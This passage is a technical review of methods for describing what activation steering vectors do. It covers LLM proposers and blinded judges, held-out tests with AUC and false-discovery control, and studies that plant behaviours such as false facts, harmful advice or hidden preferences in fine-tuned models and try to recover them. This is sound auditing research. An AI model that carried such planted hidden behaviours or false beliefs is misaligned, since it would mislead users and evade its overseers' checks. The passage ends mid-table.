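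It's unclear how far these results carry over to steering. Two releases of a model, or a model before and after fine-tuning, can differ in dozens of ways, so 40 statements may be a reasonable number to ask for. But a weak steering vector may change only one or two things. In that case, most of the differences a language model lists between two answers will be due to chance, and the pair-by-pair pipeline will have more noise to remove.

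### How abstract a description should be

The two methods differed most clearly in how general their statements were. Three language models rated each statement from 1, for patterns in single words or punctuation, to 5, for broad tendencies in behaviour. Across the three comparisons, the pair-by-pair pipeline averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the feature method between 2.4 and 3.5. Kempf and colleagues caution that the absolute scores are hard to interpret, but the pair-by-pair pipeline scored higher in every comparison.

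For example, the newer Gemini release used Markdown tables, which are written with vertical bars and hyphens, in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older one. Both methods found this difference.

| | Pair-by-pair pipeline | Feature method |
|---|---|---|
| What the newer release does more | "uses tables to present organized and structured information" | uses the pipe and hyphen characters of Markdown tables |
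| Abstraction score | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| Accuracy on new prompts | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Share of new prompts where it applies | 11.4% | 9.2% |

On these prompts the two statements are almost interchangeable, and no test on similar text will show which is better. A few lines of code can check the lower-level one, which is how the researchers got the figures of 0.7% and 13.9%. The higher-level one is more useful for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. If the model really favours organised information, it may also write more lists when tables aren't available, which a reader couldn't predict from a statement about vertical bars.

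But an abstract description can also claim too much. Ronge and colleagues, for example, found a feature for the letters "coff". A proposer that reads steered text full of coffee will probably write "talks about coffee", or even "talks about hot drinks", and either could pass a test on ordinary prompts. The mistake shows up only on a prompt such as one about a funeral, where "coff" can begin "coffin". So when candidates at several levels describe the same effect, it is best to keep them all and look for prompts on which their predictions differ.

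### What to tell the proposer

Without instructions, proposers often write statements that a judge can't check on a single text. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rewrite comparisons such as "contain longer sentences than those from group B" as "contain long sentences". Even after this step, their comparison of reviews of two airlines included the candidate "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful", which could be true of only one set. A proposer that is told which texts are steered could make the same mistake with a statement like "shows the influence of the steering vector".

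The goal they added in 2023 clearly improved the proposals. They built 300 artificial problems in which the two sets differed both in the way the user asked about and in a more conspicuous way. For example, the user might ask about topic when one set was about sport and in English, and the other was about art and in French. With GPT-4 as the proposer and a second model to rank the candidates, the top description was right 27% of the time with the goal and 15% without it. Some of this gap is due to the test's design, because without the goal the proposer has no information about which difference counts. But on 100 real problems, the researchers rated 79% of the candidates proposed with the goal as relevant and 52% of those proposed without it, without knowing which were which.

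This is the closest evidence on whether to tell the proposer that one set is steered, since the goal included how the two collections were produced. It doesn't settle the question, because the goal also named the kind of difference to look for, which nobody can do for an unknown vector. Knowing that the prompts are the same should help the proposer disregard what the prompts call for. But the word "steering" could lead it to guess at sentiment or tone, or to treat every clumsy sentence as an effect of the vector.

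A reasonable compromise is to tell the proposer that one model wrote both sets from the same prompts under two settings, but to withhold which set was steered, where the vector came from, and any label it has. The sets can be given neutral names, which are swapped in half of the batches to guard against the proposer favouring one side. If the user cares about a particular kind of change, such as a change in honesty, a second run can ask the proposer to look for it. Candidates from that run need to pass the same tests as the others.

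The choice of texts for the prompt can also affect the result. Zhong and colleagues balanced the texts so that no word appeared much more often on one side, to stop GPT-3 from merely reporting that one set used a certain word more. This would be a bad idea for a steering vector. If its only effect is to make the model mention coffee, balancing the word "coffee" removes that effect from the texts in the prompt. Picking the most distinctive texts with a classifier, as in the 2022 system, is safer, but at a high steering strength these may be the broken ones.

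There is little evidence on how much the exact wording of the request matters. Zhong and colleagues say they had no budget to test this, and Dunlap and colleagues warn that running VibeCheck twice can give different lists. It is therefore worth running the proposer several times, phrasing the request differently each time, and giving more weight to descriptions that recur.

### How many candidates to request

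Published systems produce anywhere from one statement per group of prompts to 60 for the whole comparison. The VisDiff results support keeping at least several, because the best of the top five descriptions did much better than the one ranked first.

Asking for a few statements from each of many batches will usually produce more distinct descriptions than asking for a long list from one batch. In a small trial by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote four to six valid statements for a pair of text groups, and about a third of these were variations on another one. Their full system also produced near-duplicates, such as "mentions the staff being rude and unhelpful" and a statement about the staff's rude and unprofessional attitude. Pope and colleagues find the remaining duplicates by comparing the judge's scores. If two descriptions score high on the same texts and low on the same texts, one of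 them can be dropped.

Every extra candidate also has to be tested, and testing is most of the work. The 2022 system tested about 60 candidates on 400 pairs of texts, with each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the text that comes first, so it ran its verifier about 48,000 times for a single comparison. Costs have fallen a lot since then, and Pope and colleagues paid about nine cents to generate and test each description. But a longer list also makes it more likely that a wrong description passes by chance, so it needs a stricter test.

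### Statements that bundle several traits

Proposers tend to put several differences into one sentence. An early completion from GPT-3 was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes one claim about each set. Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by banning the word "group" and ending the output at the first comma or full stop.

The problem has grown as newer proposers write longer sentences. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning produced by the model DeepSeek-R1. One of their descriptions contrasted narrative asides, contradictory claims and the occasional endorsement of something problematic with step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits and transparency. They explain that their procedure encourages this because the proposer's task is to help a judge tell the two models apart, and every additional clue helps, whether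 or not it is related to the others.

The feature method can also combine several traits in one statement, since it has to condense many labels into a few statements. One of its statements about the Qwen model combined using more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects with promoting rapid growth strategies. The judge agreed with this statement in 82% of the cases where it applied, but that figure doesn't show whether the pronouns contributed to the agreement.

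Adding a useless clause to a description doesn't always lower its *V*. Suppose that, in the invented coffee example, all the texts about coffee are in the first person. Then "mentions coffee in the first person" is true of 7 of the 10 steered texts and 1 of the 10 unsteered ones, so its *V* is 0.6, the same as for "mentions coffee". A reader of the longer description would think that the vector promotes the first person, although being in the first person has a *V* of 0 on its own.

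The instructions can prevent some of this. VibeCheck tells the model that merges the axes to allow only one concept per axis, and gives it examples of bad axes. One mixes precise wording with complex structure, and another uses "high quality", which is too vague to check. Pope and colleagues instead accept bundled descriptions and split them afterwards. A language model reads all the descriptions that passed the test and writes a short list of themes. For the DeepSeek comparison, these were staying on task, accepting human oversight, and avoiding harm and deception. The themes are easier to read than the original sentences, but Pope and colleagues tested only the sentences and suggest testing the themes as a next step.

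For a steering vector, it is best to split each bundled statement into parts before testing and have the judge score each part separately. The original statement should also be tested, because the vector's effect is sometimes the combination itself. For example, a vector might make the model give bad advice in a confident tone without making it more confident in general. The full statement would then score well even though "sounds confident" would score poorly on its own.

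## Testing a description on unseen samples

A proposer can nearly always find something to write, because any two small sets of texts differ in some way. Suppose it reads 20 steered and 20 unsteered texts, and each of 200 properties, such as mentioning a dog or ending with a question, is true of 15% of texts with or without the vector. On average, four or five of the properties will still appear in at least five more steered texts than unsteered ones. The proposer is likely to report these properties because it is looking for differences. The differences will look convincing in the original texts but mostly disappear in new ones.

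Zhong and colleagues withheld half of each text collection from their 2023 system. When the system compared reviews of Air Canada with reviews of its low-price subsidiary, it gave "mentions lack of legroom" a score of 0.38 on the half it could see. Crowdworkers' judgments of texts from the other half gave a score (*V*) of 0.16. The score fell for all five findings that the paper presents in detail. Part of the drop may come from people judging differently from the model, so it doesn't show exactly how much the descriptions had fitted chance patterns.

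### Splitting by prompt

The held-out texts should come from prompts that the proposer never saw. Suppose the vector changes the answers to one question about weekend plans from the cinema to hiking, but has no similar effect on other prompts. If the proposer reads some answers to that question and the judge tests the description on other answers to it, "mentions hiking" will pass. The difference is real, but it describes the vector poorly because it appears on only one prompt. Repeated answers to one prompt can also be nearly identical, so that the judge is effectively rereading what the proposer read. Pope and colleagues therefore put all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split.

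It makes sense to keep a prompt, its paraphrases and every text generated from them on the same side of the split between samples used to write the description and samples used to test it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this same group as one unit in all its statistics.

### The pipeline of Pope and colleagues

The most complete published version of such a test compares an original model with a modified one. In a steering experiment, the unsteered and steered runs would take their places. The pipeline works as follows:

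1. It groups related prompts into contexts. Pope and colleagues used three collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements, and the model says whether it would make each one. BOLD consists of sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, which they grouped into 50 clusters. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, in 15 clusters.
2. Both models answer the same prompts. Within each context, the pipeline sets some prompts aside for testing.
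3. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of answers from the remaining prompts and writes one description of how the models differ, in at most 100 words. Showing it 10 or 30 pairs made little difference.
4. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, acts as the judge. It reads the description and a single held-out answer with its prompt, without knowing which model wrote the answer. It then gives a number from 0 to 100 for how well the answer matches the description of one of the models. It scores equal numbers of answers from both, between 80 and 400 in total per description.
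5. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested.
6. For each description that passes, the judge also scores answers from other contexts.

The blinding in step 4 is essential. A judge that knew which answers were steered could give them high scores for any plausible description.

### From scores to a decision

The test in step 5 is the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. It compares every steered text with every unsteered one and counts 1 if the steered text scores higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The total is called *U*, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUC:

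AUC = *U* / (*n*₁*n*₀)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of steered and unsteered texts. Suppose three steered texts score 80, 60 and 60, and three unsteered ones score 70, 60 and 20. The steered text with 80 scores higher than all three unsteered texts, which adds 3 to *U*. Each steered text with 60 scores higher than one unsteered text and ties with another, which adds 1.5. *U* is therefore 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 out of 9, so the AUC is 0.67. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the judge had given 95 instead of 80. This is useful because nobody knows what a score of 95 from a language model means. The 2022 system by Zhong and colleagues used a closely related score, the chance of picking the right text from a random pair using the description.

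If the description made no difference, the AUC would vary around 0.5 by chance. Without ties, its standard deviation would be

√((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀))

The test turns the AUC's distance from 0.5 into a p-value, the probability of an AUC at least this high if the two sets had the same distribution of scores. It is one-sided, so only an AUC above 0.5 counts. This matters because a proposer sometimes gets the direction wrong. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 occasionally worded a difference so ambiguously that the judge separated the models in the wrong direction. Such a description picks up a real difference between the texts, but the test rejects it because it would mislead a reader.

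Testing many descriptions requires a further step. At a cut-off of 0.05, a hundred useless descriptions would yield about five that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted descriptions that are wrong. It sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with

(*i* / *M*) × *q*

where *q* is the tolerated rate. It finds the last position at which the p-value is below this threshold and accepts every description up to that point. Pope and colleagues set *q* to 0.05 for each collection of prompts. Zhong and colleagues used 0.10 for 21 findings and kept 13.

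### Results with prompted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find a known difference by instructing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer like someone with a particular trait and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. They tested 36 traits, such as narcissism, an interest in art, and belief in Taoism, and ran each one four times. For each trait, the contexts were the statements written for the other 35, so no context was directly about the trait being tested.

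On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed. Their mean AUC was 0.94 in the context where GPT-5 had found them and 0.88 in other contexts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded whether each description named the planted trait. At least one did in every run, but that is a lenient standard with 35 attempts. The average is more informative, with about 65% of the contexts leading to a description that named the trait.

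For example, one version of the model was told to answer as a Hindu. When asked whether it would say that same-sex attraction is natural, it discussed the Vedas and dharma, while the ordinary model answered as a neutral AI. GPT-5 mentioned answers given "through a Hindu-dharma lens" in its description of this context, and the grader counted the description as a match.

A wish to influence the world was detectable in 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid the role. Support for gun rights was detectable in 46%, more likely because few of the other statements gave the model occasion to express it. More varied prompts would help reveal support for gun rights, but not a trait that the model hardly expresses. The statements opposing LGBTQ rights revealed 87% of the other traits, compared with 41% for the statements about political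 conservatism, so a set of prompts for an unknown vector should probably include some contentious ones.

### Results for distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues then applied the pipeline to three changes whose side effects nobody had listed in advance:

- **Distillation:** Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1
- **Knowledge editing:** Llama 3 8B before and after a direct change to its weights that replaced ten facts
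- **Unlearning:** Llama 2 7B before and after training meant to make it forget Harry Potter

The figures are averages over three runs, and the AUCs cover only descriptions that passed.

| Change | Prompts | Descriptions that passed | AUC within context | AUC across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
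| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

For unlearning, GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions of how the two models differed on the Persona prompts, and the test rejected all of them, which is one of the more reassuring results. The judge scored 400 answers per description for unlearning, compared with 200 for knowledge editing and 120 for distillation, so the test was most sensitive for unlearning and a lack of data doesn't explain the rejections. On BOLD, the test accepted descriptions of the unlearned model leaving more blanks and giving vaguer or less accurate completions, but none of these descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

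A free description can reveal changes that a standard measurement barely registers, as happened with knowledge editing. The probability of answering yes or no to each Persona statement moved by only about 0.015 on average, yet the descriptions show that the edited model often turned conversational answers into something like a psychological questionnaire, with diagnostic labels and rating scales. It also drifted towards politics in Albania, Belarus and the USSR. One of the ten edits had changed a person's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania.

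The AUC across contexts measures how well a description applies beyond the prompts that suggested it. In one BOLD context, the original model described people as entertainers, while the edited model described them as political figures. That description had an AUC of 0.88 within its context but 0.56 elsewhere, so it would be a bad summary of the edit's general effect. A description of the distilled model's step-by-step analysis of narcissistic statements had an AUC of 0.90 within its context and 0.87 elsewhere. For a steering vector, a large gap between the two AUCs suggests that the description should include the context, for example "when asked about actors, describes them as politicians".

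### What should carry over to steering

Pope and colleagues list activation editing as one way people change models, but they didn't test activation steering. The procedure should work for steering without changes, because it needs only two sets of answers to the same prompts.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of many steering methods on two models, found that intended effects and side effects generally grow together as the strength increases. An AUC therefore describes a vector at one strength, and a higher AUC may partly reflect damage to the text. The personas are also an easier case, because each came from an explicit written instruction that the model could follow without losing fluency. Results for a weak steering vector may be closer to those for unlearning, where most descriptions failed and the rest barely separated the two sets.

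The same evaluation found that steering often kept its intended effect on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, which gives some reason to expect descriptions of a vector's main effect to hold across contexts. Descriptions of side effects need more caution, because Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured. If some behaviours shift easily under almost any steering, a description of one of them could fit many different vectors, and only a comparison with other vectors would show this.

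### Frequency and accuracy

A single score can hide whether a vector has a strong effect on a few texts or a slight effect on many. Kempf and colleagues therefore use two measures. Their judge sees both answers to a held-out prompt, in random order, and decides which fits the description better or that neither does. They then compute

frequency = prompts where the judge picks either answer / all prompts

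accuracy = prompts where it picks the predicted answer / prompts where it picks either

With their single score, Jiang and colleagues report a difference of 38.1 percentage points between GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model for presenting information in tables. That figure alone doesn't tell a reader whether the rates were about 40% and 2% or 90% and 52%. For paired answers, the equivalent is the share of prompts where the judge picks the predicted answer minus the share where it picks the other:

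combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The first two rows below are an example by Kempf and colleagues. The other rows are two of their descriptions of the fine-tuned Gemma model, with the combined score calculated from their figures.

| Description | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare but reliable (invented) | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| always applies, barely informative (invented) | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |
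| produces repetitive content | 13.6% | 94.1% | 0.12 |
| makes up facts | 26.5% | 72.0% | 0.12 |

The two invented descriptions also differ in how easily chance could explain their results. With 500 prompts, the rare description is right 50 times out of 50, which is practically impossible by luck. The common one is right 275 times out of 500, which would happen by luck about 1.4% of the time, so its result could easily lose statistical significance after correcting for testing several candidate descriptions.

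Sorting by the combined score can rank the most important finding low. For the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description of its advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts), so its combined score was 0.034. The description "significantly shorter and more concise" had a combined score of about 0.73. Accuracies based on small counts are uncertain, because 17 correct answers out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

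### A worked test

Suppose a description, "includes a personal anecdote", fits 62 of 200 held-out steered texts (31%) and 30 of 200 unsteered ones (15%). These numbers are invented. The difference is

*V* = 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16

If the 400 texts are independent, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.041

and a 95% interval is 0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.041, or about 8 to 24 percentage points. The vector probably makes anecdotes more common, but the data can't distinguish a modest increase from a large one.

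The AUC is (1 + 0.16)/2 = 0.58. This sounds low for an effect that doubles the rate of anecdotes because 63% of random pairs are ties, where both texts or neither contain an anecdote, and each tie counts as half. In the terms of Kempf and colleagues, about 37% of pairs have an anecdote in exactly one text, and the steered text has it in 72% of those. The 0.58 is also not directly comparable with the AUCs of Pope and colleagues, whose scores from 0 to 100 produce fewer ties.

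For the Mann–Whitney test, the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.021 after correcting for the many ties, compared with 0.029 from the formula without ties. The AUC is 0.08 above 0.5, or 3.8 standard deviations, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00007.

Suppose the proposer wrote ten candidates, whose p-values are listed in order below. The threshold for position *i* is (*i*/10) × 0.05.

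| Position | p-value | Threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (personal anecdote) | 0.00007 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 to 10 | 0.06 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | no |

The anecdote description passes easily. The third candidate's p-value is slightly above its threshold, but the procedure accepts it because the fourth's is below its threshold. The fifth would also have passed without correction. The stricter Bonferroni rule, which compares every p-value with 0.05/10, would keep only two.

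*M* has to include every description tested, even those nobody plans to report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across all comparisons for this reason. Splitting a bundled statement into three parts, or repeating the search with the two sets swapped, adds candidates that also count toward *M*.

The calculation so far assumed that the texts are independent. If the 200 steered texts are five answers to each of 40 prompts, they may contain much less information than 200 independent texts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust the standard error for this. The adjustment is largest when all answers to a prompt agree, since each prompt then counts as a single observation, and no adjustment is needed when the answers are unrelated.

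A simple way to do this for steering is to compute the difference between the steered and unsteered rates for each prompt and treat the 40 differences as the data. If their standard deviation is 0.26, the interval is about the same as before. If it is 0.40, because the vector adds anecdotes on some prompts but not others, the standard error rises to 0.40/√40 ≈ 0.063 and the interval widens to about 3 to 29 points. The p-value rises to roughly 0.008, no longer below the strictest of the ten thresholds. Alternatively, *evalci* can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random with all their answers.

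The same concern applies to some of Pope and colleagues' results. On TruthfulQA, they sampled 20 to 100 answers per question and treated them as independent in the test, so a few of the descriptions that passed there may have passed because of a handful of questions.

### Why a description can pass with a false clause

The judge scores a description as a whole, so a description can pass even if part of it fits both sets equally well. For example, "mentions coffee in the first person" can pass if the steered samples mention coffee more often, even if both sets use the first person equally often. In that case, "in the first person" only adds noise to the scores.

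Statistically, a description is a false discovery if its scores are not higher for the predicted set. The 5% limit therefore applies to whole descriptions and does not guarantee that their parts are correct, let alone any explanations they include. For example, "includes anecdotes because it is trying to seem friendly" would pass the test as easily as "includes anecdotes".

In the persona experiment, descriptions that did *not* name the planted trait, according to the grader, still had a mean AUC of 0.90 within their contexts, compared with 0.96 for those that did. They usually named something related but less specific. With a real vector, nobody knows the right answer, so a description with an AUC of 0.90 would look like a success.

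Shortening a description and scoring it again can show which parts matter. When Pope and colleagues condensed some of their descriptions by hand, the AUC of the one about narcissistic statements fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so the missing details had helped the judge. The AUC of a description of how the distilled model handled anti-LGBTQ statements rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which suggests that the judge mostly didn't need the missing details. Rewriting a description in response to these scores uses the held-out texts to choose the wording, so testing the final version requires another set of unseen prompts.

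## Tests on vectors whose target is known

A description can pass a test on held-out samples and still miss the vector's main effect, as many of the persona descriptions in Pope and colleagues' experiment did. To measure how often descriptions are right, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. One way is to plant a behaviour in a model by fine-tuning it, compute a steering vector from the change in its activations, and have a grader compare the resulting description with the planted behaviour. Two studies have done this with dozens of models. Both treat the planted behaviour as the right answer, although it isn't necessarily what the vector does.

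### Thirty-three models and an agent with extra evidence

For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues collected 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in the middle layer's activations separately for each of the first five token positions. They then steered the fine-tuned model with these averages on 20 unrelated chat requests, at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its steered response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

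The other 32 models had three kinds of planted behaviour. GPT-5 mini graded each description from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each kind of behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Required for a grade of 2 | Required for higher grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| belief in false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees | 20 | the general topic | specific false facts |
| bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | 6 | either the topic or the fact that the advice is bad | both, plus the exact training data and the model's wider misbehaviour |
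| a guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints | 6 | something roughly related to the word | the game and the exact word |

An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the descriptions. It received one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests, plus lists of tokens that two other techniques had extracted directly from the vector. In some runs it could also send up to five prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model. For comparison, Minder and colleagues gave other agents only unsteered answers to the same 20 requests and let them send up to 50 prompts.

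| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| steered and unsteered answers, token lists | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| steered and unsteered answers, token lists | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, and the grades didn't clearly change when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the agent or when other models did the grading. The comparison agents did well on the guessing game because the models playing it generate text that openly identifies the game.

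These figures don't measure how much the steered text contributed, because the agents that had it also had the token lists, which were often enough to identify the answer. The better of the two techniques, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a short prompt that makes the model name a related token. Between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of behaviour and the model. For the cat model, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the agent could have named cats without reading any steered text. The runs without extra prompts rule out the agent's own questions as the main source of the advantage, but they don't separate the effect of the steered text from that of the token lists.

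Minder and colleagues used an embedding model to compare the answers with the fine-tuning data, and found that the steered answers were much more similar to it than the unsteered ones. This is some evidence that the texts alone contained information about the planted behaviour, though an embedding score doesn't show that a reader could have described it.

The drop from 91% to 30% also shows that most descriptions named the right topic but missed the details. For example, for a small Gemma model trained on the false baking facts, the steered answer to the joke request was a baking method with a scientific-sounding title. The agent concluded that the training had been about technical culinary instruction, which earned a 3. It found that the vector promotes baking but missed that the baking advice is wrong.

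### Equal behaviour, unequal scores

Szablewski and colleagues ran a test much closer to the procedure in this report. Their proposer read steered and unsteered answers and wrote a hypothesis about the planted behaviour. It saw no token lists and couldn't question the model. A grader then scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

The tests used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and mentioning submarines when the subject is military. Each behaviour was planted in seven ways. Six used a separate round of fine-tuning on one of three kinds of data: pairs of better and worse answers, example conversations, or documents that mention the behaviour indirectly. Each kind was used both alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, called "integrated",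 added examples of the behaviour to the data for the model's original preference training, where they made up less than 2.5% of the total. This method is meant to resemble how a model might acquire a behaviour during normal training.

A model that shows its behaviour more often might be easier to describe for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until the seven versions showed a given behaviour about equally often. In OLMo, the false baking facts appeared in 23–31% of answers to questions about cakes, Italian dishes in 9–15% of answers about food, and submarines in 75–81% of answers on military subjects. Before training, the rates were 3%, 3% and 21%. On unrelated prompts, no model in the main results showed its behaviour in more than 1% of answers.

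For each model and layer, they then did the following:

1. They computed the vector from 10,000 chat conversations, as the average change in activation at one position near the start of the answer.
2. They generated six steered and six unsteered answers, each up to 512 tokens long, to each of 20 prompts. That made 240 texts.
3. Five runs of the proposer each read all 240 texts and wrote a hypothesis.
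4. Three runs of the grader scored each hypothesis.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 sixteen times with new texts.

This gives 16 × 5 × 3 = 240 grades per model and layer, but the grades aren't independent. Fifteen come from each set of texts, and three from each hypothesis. If one set of texts contains an unusual number of submarines, all fifteen of its grades are likely to rise. The researchers allowed for this by estimating separately how much the grades varied between sets of texts, between hypotheses and between grader runs.

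The average score depended on almost everything they changed.

| What varied | Effect on the steering score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The false baking facts were generally hard to recover, although the models expressed them more often than the preference for Italian food. |
| Training method | The integrated versions scored lowest or nearly lowest for every behaviour. The order of the other methods changed from one behaviour to the next. |
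| Unrelated data in the training | There was no consistent effect. |
| Source of the training data | Submarine models trained on newly written examples scored lower than those trained on adapted existing ones. |
| Layer | The middle layer worked considerably better for Italian food, and the late layers worked better for submarines. |
| Base model | OLMo and Gemma ranked the training methods similarly for Italian food but differently for submarines. |
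| Order of the training examples | There was little effect, though the researchers tested this only on the baking facts. |

With the submarine models, the middle layer, which is the usual default, would have given a worse description than a late layer. The default may therefore be a poor choice for an unknown vector.

A small, informal check tested whether some vectors scored low only because the coherence rule had assigned them too little strength. Applying the highest strength from each group of related models to all of its members didn't raise the low scores, but applying each group's lowest strength did reduce the high ones. Too little strength can therefore hide an effect, but it probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

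Szablewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should read much into the result for any single model, and the same is true of a success rate from any single collection of models. The vectors in Minder and colleagues' study were probably easy cases. Most came from training on one narrow subject, and the planted behaviour was still recoverable when the activation difference also included all the model's ordinary chat training. When the researchers applied their methods to models with broad fine-tuning, they found little or nothing.

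### How much the unsteered samples helped

A high score would mean little if the proposer could have guessed the behaviour from ordinary answers. Szablewski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with different selections of text. They ran the half-size and steered-only versions on one late layer of OLMo.

| Texts per prompt | Total texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steered and 6 unsteered | 240 | the main result |
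| 3 steered and 3 unsteered | 120 | very similar |
| 6 steered | 120 | very similar |
| 6 unsteered | 120 | close to the minimum score for most models |

The last row shows that the successes came from steering, except for two OLMo models trained on documents about submarines. Their text revealed their training even without steering, so the main results exclude them.

The third row is more surprising, because the proposer did about as well without any unsteered samples. One likely reason is that the planted behaviours are conspicuous. One prompt asked for a bedtime story about a shy robot who learns to dance, and a submarine is clearly out of place in that story even without an unsteered version for comparison. The prompts also avoided food and military matters, so the unsteered answers were unlikely to contain the planted behaviour. And the proposer is a language model, so it can predict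 fairly well what an ordinary answer looks like.

None of this would help with a vector that makes stories end happily 60% of the time instead of 40%. To detect that change, the proposer would need this small model's usual rate of happy endings.

The grading may also understate the benefit of unsteered samples. The grader scored how relevant a hypothesis was to the planted behaviour, so a hypothesis that named submarines and also attributed the model's existing habit of writing cheerful dialogue to the vector could score about as well as one that named only submarines. Unsteered samples are most useful for ruling out such false additions, and this kind of score barely measures that.

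The result suggests that a proposer can probably find an obvious effect from steered text alone, so its prompt may be better filled with more steered samples than with unsteered ones. The judge still needs unsteered samples for testing, because *V* and the AUC cannot be computed without them. Several vectors can share one unsteered set if the model, prompts and sampling settings stay the same.

### What a low score can mean

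The average grade depends on more than the accuracy of the description method. A description is graded as matching the planted behaviour only if the model learned the behaviour, the vector carries it, steering brings it out in answers to unrelated prompts, the proposer notices it and the grader recognises it. A grade of 1 doesn't show which of these steps failed, and the description may still be correct. For example, fine-tuning on articles about submarines might mainly make the model sound like a magazine. "Writes like a magazine article" could then accurately describe the vector, but the grader would mark it wrong.

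This is especially likely in the second study because the behaviours are conditional. The submarine models are supposed to mention submarines when the subject is military. A vector averaged over all kinds of chat may represent submarines in general, or very little, since most of the conversations have nothing to do with the military. Even a vector that works perfectly might produce mentions of submarines whatever the subject, and a reader then couldn't tell from the text that the behaviour depends on a military subject.

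Szablewski and colleagues have direct evidence that vectors from equally well-trained models differ in how strongly they represent the trained behaviour. They converted the same kind of activation differences into token probabilities, and a language model that had been given the answer marked the relevant tokens. At OLMo's last layer, tokens related to submarines received an average total probability of 0.69 in the model trained only on example conversations, but 0.03 in the integrated model. Yet the two models mentioned submarines at similar rates in military contexts, in 75% and 81% of answers. A proposer that failed on the integrated model would have had much less evidence of the behaviour to use.

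Minder and colleagues tested in another way whether the vector carries what the model learned. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the fine-tuning data and replaced only the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

*h*′ = *P* *h*before + (*I* − *P*) *h*after, where *P* = *v* *v*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

*P* keeps the component along *v*, and *I* − *P* keeps everything else. If the fine-tuned model uses that component to predict its training data, changing it should make those predictions worse. The predictions got worse in all three models tested, and by much more than when the researchers used differences between random pairs of activations in place of *v*.

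The same study shows that the vector or the model can also cause a low grade. When the researchers mixed the false-fact documents with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade was above 2. The replacement test also had a smaller effect on these models, so the vector mattered less to what they had learned. The low grades therefore can't fairly be attributed to the agent alone. In a small Llama model, adding one unrelated text for every ten documents removed most of the trace, but that model had also learned the false facts less firmly, so there was less behaviour to find.

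The most direct way to find the cause is to test the planted behaviour as another candidate description. A judge can score both "mentions submarines" and the proposer's own description on held-out steered and unsteered samples, and the two results together narrow down what went wrong.

| Is the planted behaviour more common in the steered text? | Does the proposer's description pass? | Likely reason for the low grade |
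|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The proposer found a different effect and missed the planted one. |
| yes | no | The proposer failed, although the evidence was there. |
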